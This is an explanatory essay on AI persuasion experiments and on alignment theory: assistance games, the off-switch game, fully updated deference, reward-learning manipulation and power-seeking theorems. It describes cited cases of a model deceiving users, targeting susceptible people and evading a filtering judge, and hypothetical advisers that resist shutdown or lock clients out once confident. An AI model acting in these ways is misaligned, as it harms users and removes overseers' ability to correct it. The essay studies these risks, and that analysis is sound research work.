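*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with highly skilled human persuaders in four experiments, which covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. It also moved them 5.9 points further than professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

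The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The coached debaters still fell 4.1 points short of the AI. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. It lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37.

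Participants also felt less understood by the slower AI, by 6.8 points out of 100, but their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned from it fell further, by nearly 12 points. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. This is a correlation between group averages, so it doesn't prove that the claims caused the persuasion.

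Many of the human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or careful listening than on facts, but their conversations were no more persuasive than those that relied mainly on facts. The persuaders chose their own approaches, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison, but it does not suggest that attending to the individual made up for having fewer facts.

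### From changed opinions to lasting influence

Changing someone's survey answer gives an AI little influence unless the change lasts or the person acts on it. In the 2025 trial, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants from the expert trial five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Some beliefs may stay changed for longer than others. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites dialogues that reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, an effect that lasted two months.

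AI can also get people to act. In the last expert experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, while talking to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity raised it by 6.6 pence. Neither effect was detectable when participants received another bonus four and a half months later.

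In two experiments with 14,779 people, reported in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. They found no correlation between the AI's effects on what people thought and its effects on what they did. Conversations dense with information, which work best on opinions, worked less well on political action. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reviews charity conversations in which changes to an AI's emotional language or personality altered people's trust in it without consistently altering their donations. The 2025 trial measured the effect of personal data on opinions, so the small benefit it found may not carry over to behaviour.

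An effect that fades can still have permanent results if the person acts before it fades. For example, a client has to agree only once to give an assistant control of their savings. An assistant could also renew the effect every day, and the expert trial did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. Its participants were paid volunteers who typically talked to a stranger for 14 minutes. Someone who has confided in the same assistant for two years has given it far more information about themselves. Researchers have begun to follow the effects of personalised models over time, as in *Tailored to you* (2026).

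### Learning whom to manipulate

The small average gain in the 2025 trial also doesn't rule out a large effect on a few people, though nothing in the trial suggests there was one. If personal data let an AI move 2% of people by an extra 20 points and made no difference to anyone else, the average gain would be 0.4 points, almost exactly what the trial found.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* how a model could learn to find such people. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already received safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, without telling it to manipulate anyone. In each round, the users rated the model's replies, and training made replies like the popular ones more likely.

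When harmful replies could win over all the simulated users, the model began to behave harmfully within a few rounds. As a therapist, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. As a booking assistant, it claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, because users could not see the errors and disliked hearing about them.

Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible. The model learned to recognise those users from their background notes and encouraged their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did this even when the notes did not describe the susceptible users as gullible. This model scored the same as the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, because those tests did not contain the cues that set off its harmful behaviour.

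In this experiment, the model learned about individuals and gained influence over them through the same process, because telling users apart earned it better ratings. But the users were language models, and the researchers had decided in advance that some of them would reward harmful replies. The experiment shows that a model can learn in training to find and exploit people who reward harmful replies, if they exist, but not how many there are.

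Williams and colleagues cite a study of real users from the same period, in which training on human ratings taught models to convince people that wrong answers were right. The 2025 persuasion trial tested optimisation against human reactions more closely, because its reward model learned from real changes of opinion. The reward model made open-source models more persuasive and slightly less accurate, but giving it personal data added less than a point on average. That trial measured opinions about policy, though, and a lonely person's approval of a chatbot may be easier to win.

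### Recognising manipulation

Someone who can predict how a message will affect a person can also warn that person about it. Christiano has argued that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as producing one. Suppose a dishonest broker's AI drafts a hundred emails, predicts the client's reaction to each, and sends the one most likely to sell an unsuitable fund. An equally capable assistant working for the client can make the same prediction when the email arrives, then block the email or explain the mistake it is meant to cause.

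Dai had asked how a filter could tell a normal conversation about ethics from one that an AI had planned, perhaps over a very long period, to convert someone to an ideology. Christiano replied that he preferred to judge messages by their effects, without guessing whether the sender was malicious. In his model, a person's assistant makes its best guess about the judgement that person would reach after ideal deliberation. An attacker sends a message to distort the person's actual judgement, hoping that the assistant's guess will follow. If the assistant knows everything the attacker knows, the attacker can't predict which way the message will move that guess, because the assistant would have predicted the same movement and already adjusted its guess.

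For example, suppose the assistant believes that its client, after careful thought, would put 10% of their savings into the broker's fund. It predicts that the email will make the client ask for 30%, whether or not the fund is any good. When the client asks for 30%, the assistant has learned nothing about the fund or the client, so its estimate stays at 10%. If the email instead contained a good reason to invest more that neither of them had known, the estimate should rise.

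This protects the assistant's estimate, but the client still wants 30%. The assistant has to catch the email before the client reads it, change the client's mind back, or refuse an instruction. The last two options are uncomfortably close to the behaviour it is supposed to prevent.

The argument also depends on the two sides having the same information. An attacker could generate several natural-sounding messages and always send the most slanted one. The defender sees only that message, so it can tell that the message favours the fund, but it can't tell at first whether this is a coincidence. Christiano expected the pattern to become clear after a few messages. He allowed that the defence could fail when the right answer depends on information that other people have and the defender doesn't.

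Dai was more worried about philosophical mistakes that neither the person nor their assistant could detect. He also thought a filter that treated unexpected opinions as suspicious would penalise people for honestly changing their minds, until the filters determined the course of moral progress. Christiano wanted people to put off the hardest moral questions until after the dangerous period of rapid AI progress, but wasn't confident they would stop arguing about them in the meantime.

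Williams and colleagues tested this kind of defence by having GPT-4o-mini, which they chose as the better judge, remove harmful conversations from the small model's training data. In the booking task, this stopped the model from learning to lie about failed bookings. The model instead learned to talk users out of booking at all, for instance by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather, and the judge often missed this. The judge stayed the same while training kept finding replies that pleased users and got past it. A more capable defender can evidently still lose if the attacker adapts and the defender doesn't.

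False statements are easier to defend against. Participants in the expert trial could barely detect them. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Software can do much better. The automated fact-checker's ratings in the 2025 trial correlated at 0.84 with those of professionals. A fact-checker also needs no knowledge of the reader. But it would not stop a persuader who used only true claims from one side of the argument, and the made-up facts in the 2025 trial gave persuaders no advantage that they would lose by doing this.

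Simple precautions may help as well. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a general warning that people read before talking to a persuasive AI. In the expert trial, limiting the length and speed of replies reduced the AI's effect by 4.2 points. But a filter that blocked all persuasion would be useless, because language models use persuasive strategies in virtually all everyday conversations, mostly by appealing to logic or evidence (Poungpeth, *Spontaneous Persuasion*, 2026). *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which covers nine experiments with 10,101 people, separately measures how often a model uses manipulative techniques and how much it changes people's beliefs or behaviour.

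Christiano's symmetry is most convincing for predicting how a message will affect the client. The broker's AI needs only that prediction, but the client's assistant must also judge whether the client would be glad of the change after thinking it over. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that the assistant can't learn this from the client's behaviour alone. For a hidden fee, almost any reasonable assumption about the client gives the right answer. For a new religion or a change of career, the assistant could predict the client's reaction perfectly and still not know whether to step in.

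## What knowing preferences is worth to an assistant, and when learning changes them

An assistant that knows exactly what its client wants can act without asking, while one that is unsure has a reason to ask, wait and accept correction. Some researchers hope to build safe AI on that uncertainty by giving a machine the goal of serving a person's preferences without telling it what they are. The machine should then consult the person because doing so helps it reach its goal. But as it learns the person's preferences, it has less reason to ask.

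### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out a formal version of this idea, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward:

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here, s is the situation, a_H and a_R are the human's and the robot's actions, and θ is the human's preferences. The human knows θ from the start. The robot has only a probability for each possible value of θ, and it updates those probabilities as it watches the human. Both players try to maximize the expected total reward, with later rewards counting somewhat less.

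In an assistance game, the robot's goal is always the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be, which fits Christiano's *de dicto* reading of alignment. This avoids a possible problem with ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. A robot that watched someone drink coffee every morning and adopted the reward function it inferred would end up with the goal of getting coffee for itself.

The shared reward also gives the human a reason to teach. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely and hers is 0.52. If she ignored the robot, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would conclude that she preferred paperclips and make 90, worth 46.8.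 But if both understand one of each to mean that she has little preference, she can make one of each, worth 1, and the robot will make 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.04 on her own items and gains 3.2 on the robot's.

The robot benefits from this only if it can predict how she communicates. The aim is to know her preferences, but the robot learns them by modelling her behaviour.

### The off-switch game

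In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when such a robot would let someone turn it off. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human. It can act immediately without consulting the human, or it can announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. It can also switch itself off. Either kind of shutdown is worth 0.

Suppose an adviser is considering moving a client's savings into a fund that locks the money up for five years. This is worth +10 if the client wants growth and −6 if the client will need the money sooner, and the adviser thinks the two are equally likely. If the adviser acts at once, the average result is:

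0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−6) = 2

If it asks a client who never makes mistakes, the client will approve the good move and block the bad one:

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

Real clients sometimes block a good move or approve a bad one. If the client errs with probability e, deferring yields:

0.5 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.5 × (−6) × e = 5 − 8e

This is more than 2 when e is below 0.375, so the adviser should defer even to a client who is wrong a third of the time.

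Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved in general that if the human never errs, waiting is never worse than the other options, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. This is because free information can't make a sensible decision-maker worse off on average.

The result is much less reassuring once the human can err and the robot has learned something. The table shows the same calculation for an adviser that is now more confident the client wants growth.

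| Adviser's confidence that the move is good | Value of acting | Value of asking a client who never errs | Asking pays if the client's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5 | 37.5% |
| 80% | 6.8 | 8 | 13% |
| 95% | 9.2 | 9.5 | 3.1% |
| 99% | 9.84 | 9.9 | 0.6% |

The better an adviser understands its client's preferences, the less reason it has to leave the client in charge. If the adviser is 95% confident about what the client wants, a client who makes one mistake in twenty is already too unreliable to be worth asking.

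Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Advantage of deferring = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(C)

E[π′] measures how much more likely the human is to allow an action as its value rises, averaged over the robot's beliefs. P(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of hearing from someone whose decisions track the action's value. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the overruling were random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) modelled the human as a person with limited rationality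 who sends the machine messages about their preferences, and again found that a machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

People sometimes need an assistant to defer to them less. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to nursery should not offer the toddler an off switch. An adviser that is justifiably 95% confident also does better by acting (an expected payoff of 9.2) than by asking a client who errs 10% of the time (8.5).

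The danger comes from confidence that the evidence doesn't support. Suppose the adviser is 95% confident when the true chance is 50%. It will act, and the client will gain 2 on average, compared with 4.2 if the adviser had asked. The adviser also has to estimate e, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that it can't do this from the client's behaviour alone.

A designer could try to keep the robot willing to defer by making it treat its information about people as less reliable than it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated this and found that the robot was most useful to its users when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it defer more but reduced its usefulness, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from. An assistant with thousands of possible actions would therefore lose the most usefulness if designers added uncertainty this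 way.

### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn about U from those sources, and then decide for itself.

*Problem of fully updated deference*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), develops this into an objection to the whole approach. If an AI defers to people because they know something about its goal that it doesn't, it would do even better to learn this by observing them. Once it has learned all it can, it has no more reason to defer. An AI that foresees this also has a reason to resist shutdown now, so that it is still running when it finishes learning.

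The savings example shows when this would pay. Suppose the adviser can lock the client out of the account, study years of their emails, and then decide for itself, making the wrong decision with probability f. If the study costs c, this plan yields:

5 − 8f − c

If the client errs 10% of the time, asking yields 4.2. An adviser that expects to err only 2% of the time expects 4.64 from locking the client out, after a 0.2 penalty for doing so. If the client never erred, locking them out could not beat asking. In this simple case, the objection holds only if the AI expects to judge the client's interests better than the client does, and an AI that keeps getting better at understanding people will eventually expect that.

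If the AI were right, the client would have little to complain about except losing control. The objection concerns an AI whose method of learning preferences is faulty. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that was meant to serve human preferences but cares only about making paperclips in people's favourite colour. When people try to shut it down, they argue that it should let them because they know the colour and it doesn't. The AI asks them what the colour is, and once they answer, it no longer needs them. Its designers had hoped that deference would protect them from mistakes in the learning method, but the AI stops deferring as soon as it has finished learning by that method.

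The MIRI essay considers several repairs. Designers could make the AI believe it can't learn its true goal by watching people. But the AI defers only because it thinks people's actions reflect that goal, and if they do, it can learn from them. Designers could instead make the AI uncertain in a way that no evidence could resolve. Such an AI would eventually conclude it had learned all it could, and would pursue the average of the remaining possibilities as if that were a fixed goal. It would also resist changes to its learning method, for the same reason an AI with a fixed goal resists changes to that goal.

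Stuart Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and worked on both of the original games, replied through Astral Codex Ten. He treats "do nothing and keep observing" as another action in the off-switch game. If observing is certain to be harmless, nobody has reason to object. If it might do harm, for example because the AI is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, the AI should announce that it plans to keep observing and wait for people to decide. This is a good answer if the AI trusts people to decide well. If it thinks they often get such decisions wrong, the calculations in the table apply to this decision too.

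Russell's other main reply is that the AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given every better goal a starting probability of zero. Even if they had left out the correct goal, he argued, they might have included one very close to it. An AI that pursued a goal "0.1% different" would still give people 99.9% of the benefit, probably far more than they could achieve alone. Yudkowsky answered that the AI doesn't have to become certain before it acts. It stops investigating when more evidence is no longer worth the effort of gathering it, then acts on its average guess. He expects that average to be disastrously far from human values for any learning rule that anyone can currently write down.

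According to Astral Codex Ten, the crux is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nothing could correct. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem gives Yudkowsky some support, because every learning rule contains normative assumptions that observation can't check, but it doesn't establish how large the resulting errors would be. Russell's 0.1% figure doesn't settle this either, because it measures the benefit people lose, and he and Yudkowsky disagree about how much people would lose from a small mistake in the learning rule.

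Both sides expect a capable AI to learn a lot about what people want. The forum post *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?* calls this the easy step, and adds that even a permanently misaligned agent would learn people's preferences because the knowledge is useful. An AI's efforts to learn people's preferences are therefore weak evidence that it intends to satisfy them.

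### A test in Minecraft

Astral Codex Ten also reported a more practical doubt, that nobody knew how to build assistance games into modern AI. Deep learning rewards a system for hitting a target and has no obvious way to represent uncertainty about what that target is. Russell replied that this was true only of pure deep learning, and mentioned AlphaZero, a game-playing program that combines a neural network with old-fashioned search.

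Computation was another obstacle, because the assistant has to plan while tracking every goal the human might have. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation by an exponential factor, using the fact that the human already knows the goal. It also relaxed the assumption that the human behaves rationally. Experiments still remained tiny, with fewer than 20 possible goals.

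*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistance game with more than 10^400 possible goals. A human builds a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, following a blueprint that the assistant can't see. The two share a score, which rises by one when either places or removes a block correctly and falls by one when either makes a mistake.

A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed at this. Early in training, the assistant usually guessed wrong about the blueprint and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding it only for its own blocks, which helped slightly, but they warned that this could be dangerous because the assistant might then have a reason to stop the human from building, so that it could place the blocks itself.

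Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero and separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. Its neural network suggests an action, estimates future reward, and predicts both the blueprint and the human's next move. A search procedure uses these outputs to try out possible futures. Working with a simulated human, this assistant built 27% of the house, while the best version of the standard algorithm built 7%. The simulated human needed 158 building actions instead of 200, and the pair finished 80% of the house instead of 71%.

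The assistant's usefulness depended on how well the simulated human resembled a real one. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried simulated humans that built almost optimally, including one that approximated Boltzmann rationality. These finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%, and they predicted people's individual moves poorly. The best assistants generally came from simulated humans that combined planning with imitation of five people recorded building houses. These simulated humans worked at about the speed of real people.

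Real participants then built the same house alone and with three helpers. They rated the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.0 for an expert human and 1.7 for an AI trained to imitate an expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. The assistant had learned to follow up on corrections, so when it built a wall too high and the participant removed a block or two, it removed the rest of the extra blocks.

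This is good evidence that an assistant can work usefully towards a goal it doesn't know, at a much larger scale than in earlier work. It is also evidence that understanding people can't be cleanly separated from predicting them, because the assistant used both a guess at the blueprint and a forecast of the human's next move. But the game had no off switch, so it didn't test whether the assistant would keep deferring as it learned. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't compare their method with full RLHF, which is hard to apply to this game.

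They suggest a similar way to train chatbots. One language model would play a user with a written description of a task, and the assistant would have to learn the task through conversation. Another model would read the description and judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would get no reward for misleading the user if the judge noticed. For a coding assistant, hidden tests could replace the judge. Both versions require the user's goal to be written down before the conversation starts.

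### When asking becomes steering

People's goals in life are less settled than a blueprint, and an assistant can often affect the answers it learns from. Suppose an adviser has to serve whichever goal its client names. There is a 60% chance that the client will name goal A, a house deposit, which the adviser can serve well enough to score 10. There is a 40% chance that the client will name goal B, early retirement, which is harder and scores 4. If the adviser simply asks, it expects:

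0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6

If it first persuades the client to say A, it scores 10. It would be worth spending up to 2.4 on the persuasion.

In a true assistance game this would backfire, because the reward depends on what the client really wants. Suppose a client who wants early retirement gets no value from a house deposit. Persuading everyone to say A would then yield only 6, less than asking would. Persuasion corrupts the adviser's evidence about the client's goal and so makes it worse at its job. The adviser gains from persuasion only when its designers have let the client's answer determine the goal instead of treating it as evidence.

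Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, had already described the problem of agents that influence which values they will come to have. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, gave it a precise form. They describe a learning process by the probability it assigns to each reward function after each complete history of actions and observations. The process is unriggable if the agent's choices can't change the reward function it will end up with on average. That is, for every history so far, this sum is the same whatever policy π the agent follows from then on:

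Σ P(complete history | history so far, π) × (average reward function after that complete history)

Otherwise the process is riggable. The adviser's process is riggable because asking leads on average to a mixture of 60% A and 40% B, while persuading leads to A alone.

The stronger property is being uninfluenceable. A process has it if the right reward function is a fact about the world, and the agent's experience only helps it work out which world it is in:

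P(R | history) = Σ P(R | world) × P(world | history), with the sum running over all possible worlds

Armstrong and colleagues use the example of a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what the first parent they ask tells them. Becoming a banker is worth 10 and becoming a doctor is worth 1. If the parents are certain to agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either of them reveals the same fact. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask. If each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, because the odds are even whichever parent the child asks. It can still be influenced, though, because when the parents disagree, no prior fact determines the right career, and the answer depends on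 which parent the child asks.

An uninfluenceable process is always unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be influenceable. Armstrong and colleagues proved that, over a large enough set of possible worlds, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average reward function after every history, which therefore leads to the same optimal behaviour.

An agent can still manipulate a learning process that is unriggable. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and the agent's goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals, so that it earns its reward if its opponent wins. The chance that its goal will be "white wins" is one half whether or not it swaps, so the process is unriggable. The agent will still make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than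 winning.

A riggable learning process can also give an agent a reason to avoid learning what people want, if the answer would leave it with a harder goal. Armstrong and colleagues trained agents on a small grid with money one step away in one direction and a doctor's stethoscope one step away in the other. In one version, both parents were certain to say "doctor". An agent that had asked neither parent counted each career as half right, so the money was still worth 5 to it. It went straight for the money without asking, and scored 4.9 by its own accounting but −0.1 by the goal it would have learned.

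A designer can make any learning process uninfluenceable by basing the goal on what would have happened without the agent. If an agent's goal is set by a note its owners will put in an envelope in an hour, the agent can write the note itself. It gains nothing by doing so if the goal is instead what they would have written had they never switched it on. On the grid, an agent whose goal was whatever the mother would say if asked went straight to the stethoscope and scored 0.9.

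This remedy takes away much of people's ability to correct the agent. Armstrong and colleagues expect any process that people can modify while it runs to be riggable, so designers who want an uninfluenceable one have to decide a great deal in advance, including definitions of "asking" and "parent" precise enough for a machine. If a client learned something from the adviser and changed their mind for a good reason, the change wouldn't count. Designers could settle for an unriggable process, which they can construct algebraically, but then they have to accept the kind of manipulation in the chess example.

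### Preferences that change under influence

An uninfluenceable process assumes that the right goal exists independently of the assistant. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the person's actual preferences change, partly because of what the AI does. In its model, each action can change both the state of the world and θ, which here includes the person's beliefs and emotions as well as their preferences. Each value of θ has its own reward function, so the same event can be good under one and bad under another.

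In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob currently rates being shown one at −100, but seeing it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further one at +100. If leaving him alone scores 0, a system that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur will score higher by showing him theories from the third step onward. No policy is best by the standards of both the current Bob and the conspiracy theorist he could become.

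The same numbers could describe someone who hates exercise until they get fit, and most people would approve of a trainer who pushed that person through the first month. Ignoring the version of Bob that the AI created is the obvious response, but the same rule would also ignore the person who got fit. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure alone may not reveal which influence is legitimate, so here too somebody has to supply a normative assumption.

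In their second example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. If he becomes one, he will hate it. They use cases like these to test eight objectives that a designer might give an AI.

| Objective | Whose preferences count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | The AI turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, because his later approval outweighs his first objection |
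| Final reward | The person's at the end | Any influence is acceptable if the person ends up endorsing it |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | The AI blocks later changes of mind, or keeps Derek writing poetry that he has come to hate |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had at each moment without the AI | The AI still pushes Derek into poetry, and has no reason to help people develop better preferences than they would have reached alone |
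| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the AI must leave the natural course of their preferences unchanged | Often the AI can do nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | The AI still offers clickbait, and it can't plan |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose the set, and pursuing it may still change the person's preferences |
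| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Often the AI can do nothing |

Several of these resemble current practice. Recommender systems that learn from clicks over time come close to real-time reward. RLHF resembles final reward because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. Williams and colleagues' simulated users rewarded a chatbot for this kind of influence.

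The initial-reward objective can harm people, though it seems the safest because an AI that ignores future preferences should have no reason to change them. In the poetry example, the AI isn't trying to change Derek's preferences, but the life he now wants would change them, and the AI doesn't count his later misery. The AI can also preserve preferences it shouldn't. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, it will keep him one and draw him back in if he starts to lose interest.

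Limiting how far ahead the AI plans helps with some kinds of influence. A system that plans only one step ahead can't carry out a manipulation that takes ten, and it won't accept a loss now for approval later. But it also doesn't account for the delayed harm of clickbait, which gets clicks immediately and later makes users stop trusting the recommendations. YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid clickbait. Carroll and colleagues found that no single planning length removes every incentive to influence people.

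Two of the eight objectives are much more cautious. Constrained real-time reward forbids the AI to alter the course of a person's preferences at all, which would rule out even the influence of a good teacher or therapist. ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues devised, allows influence if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as having no AI. Among the policies that meet this condition, it picks one for which any alternative that is better for some versions is worse for others. In Bob's case only inaction qualifies, because one version of him objects to anything else.

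Carroll and colleagues offer these small invented examples as proof that each objective can fail. The examples don't show how often it would fail with real users. The model also requires a description of what would have happened without the AI, which is hard to give for an assistant that someone talks to every day. On the other hand, it assumes that the designer already knows every preference the person could have and what would cause each change. A perfect understanding of the person would therefore not solve the problem, and it would include knowing how to change them.

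An adviser that followed ParetoUD could move idle cash into an otherwise identical account with a higher interest rate, since both a cautious client and a reckless one would approve. It could not talk the client out of selling in a crash if the panicking version of the client would rather have sold. Carroll and colleagues think designers will have to either accept such caution or decide for themselves which influence is acceptable. They are cautiously optimistic because people usually help each other acceptably without a theory of which preferences should count.

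## Gaining influence first and settling what to want later

An adviser can pay off a client's expensive debts and build up their savings before anyone has decided which of the client's preferences should count, because money helps satisfy most of them. If influence in general is useful in the same way, an AI could gain a lot of it for the people it serves while knowing little about what they ultimately want. An AI with its own goals could gain influence over people in much the same way.

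### Why most goals need the same things

Suppose an adviser has to choose for a client between a non-refundable deposit on a boat and cash that could later pay for either a house or early retirement. The client values one of these three outcomes at 3, another at 2 and the last at 1, but the adviser doesn't know which is which. There are six ways to match the values to the outcomes. The boat comes first in two of them, and the house or early retirement comes first in the other four, so cash is the better choice for two-thirds of the clients the adviser might have.

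Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved general versions of this result. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, and a reward function R gives each state a number. V*(s) is the most reward the agent can expect from state s onwards if it always acts perfectly, with each step counting only a fraction γ as much as the one before. They define a state's power by averaging over many possible reward functions:

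POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (V*(s) − R(s))

Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it can't affect. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts the total into an average reward per step.

In their example, an agent starts at a junction with three exits. One leads to permanent shutdown, a single state that the agent can never leave. The right-hand exit leads to a room with two states, and the agent can stay in either. The left-hand room also has two states, but the agent can stay in only one and has to leave the other after each visit. If the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. Each state in the right-hand room has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. The state where the agent can stay in the left-hand room has a power between these, about 0.59 when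 γ is 0.9.

The theorems don't depend on the rewards being random. Swapping the two rooms' rewards turns any reward function that favours going left into one that favours going right. So whatever the rewards are, going right is optimal for at least as many rearrangements of them as going left. Turner and colleagues also proved that for an agent that maximises its long-run average reward, avoiding shutdown is optimal under at least half of the rearrangements. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raised this minimum to three-quarters for the same example, where the agent could settle in three states other than shutdown. The share can be much higher in a world with more options. In Pac-Man, for example, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it optimal to die immediately.

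These proofs separate influence from knowledge of values, but not from knowledge of people. An agent that acts perfectly already knows what each of its actions will lead to, including how any people in its world will react. Those reactions are the human policy that Gorman and Armstrong worried about. The theorems show that most goals favour keeping options open, but not how much an agent has to understand about people to do it.

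### When nobody can say which option gives more power

Turner and colleagues proved their results for perfect agents in finite worlds that the agents can fully observe. They expect the main conclusions to hold more widely, but they also describe an environment in which gaining power is a detour for most reward functions.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses a more general model. His agent makes a series of choices, with chance events in between, and ends at one of several outcomes. At each point it can choose between lotteries, which are sets of probabilities for the outcomes, such as a 70% chance of a house and a 30% chance of nothing. An agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. Tarsney asks what an agent with random goals would do. "Random" here means only that the method of drawing the goals favours no outcome, rules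 out no goals, and never produces an agent that is indifferent to everything.

| What position A offers, compared with position B | What an agent with random goals chooses |
|---|---|
| Every lottery B offers, and others too | A is more likely than B |
| Every lottery B offers, with room to improve on it in every direction | A, almost certainly |
| A relabelled copy of every lottery B offers, and others too | A is at least as likely as B |
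| A relabelled copy of every lottery B offers, with room to improve on it in every direction | A is more likely than B |

Relabelling means ignoring which outcomes a position offers and looking only at how much control it gives over them. In this sense, a client choosing between a house and a flat has as much power as one choosing between a boat and a caravan.

If extra money raises a client's chance of success whatever they are trying to do, nearly every client would accept at least a small risk to get it. But as Tarsney points out, real choices usually close off some possibilities while opening others, so one position rarely offers everything that another does.

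He also proved that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. Suppose a client's life could turn out in four ways. An insurance plan lets the client rule out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. A business venture lets the client raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. A client who would be content with anything except poverty values poverty at 0 and everything else at 1, so they prefer the insurance, which is worth 1 to them, to the venture, which is worth 0.83. A client who cares only about owning a restaurant values that at 1 and everything else at 0, so they prefer the venture, which is worth 0.5 to them, to the insurance, which is worth 0.33.

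An adviser therefore can't always tell which plan gives a client more useful influence without knowing something about the client's preferences. In this example, it only has to know whether the client is easy or hard to please. It doesn't have to know which outcome the client fears or hopes for, as long as the client will make that choice later.

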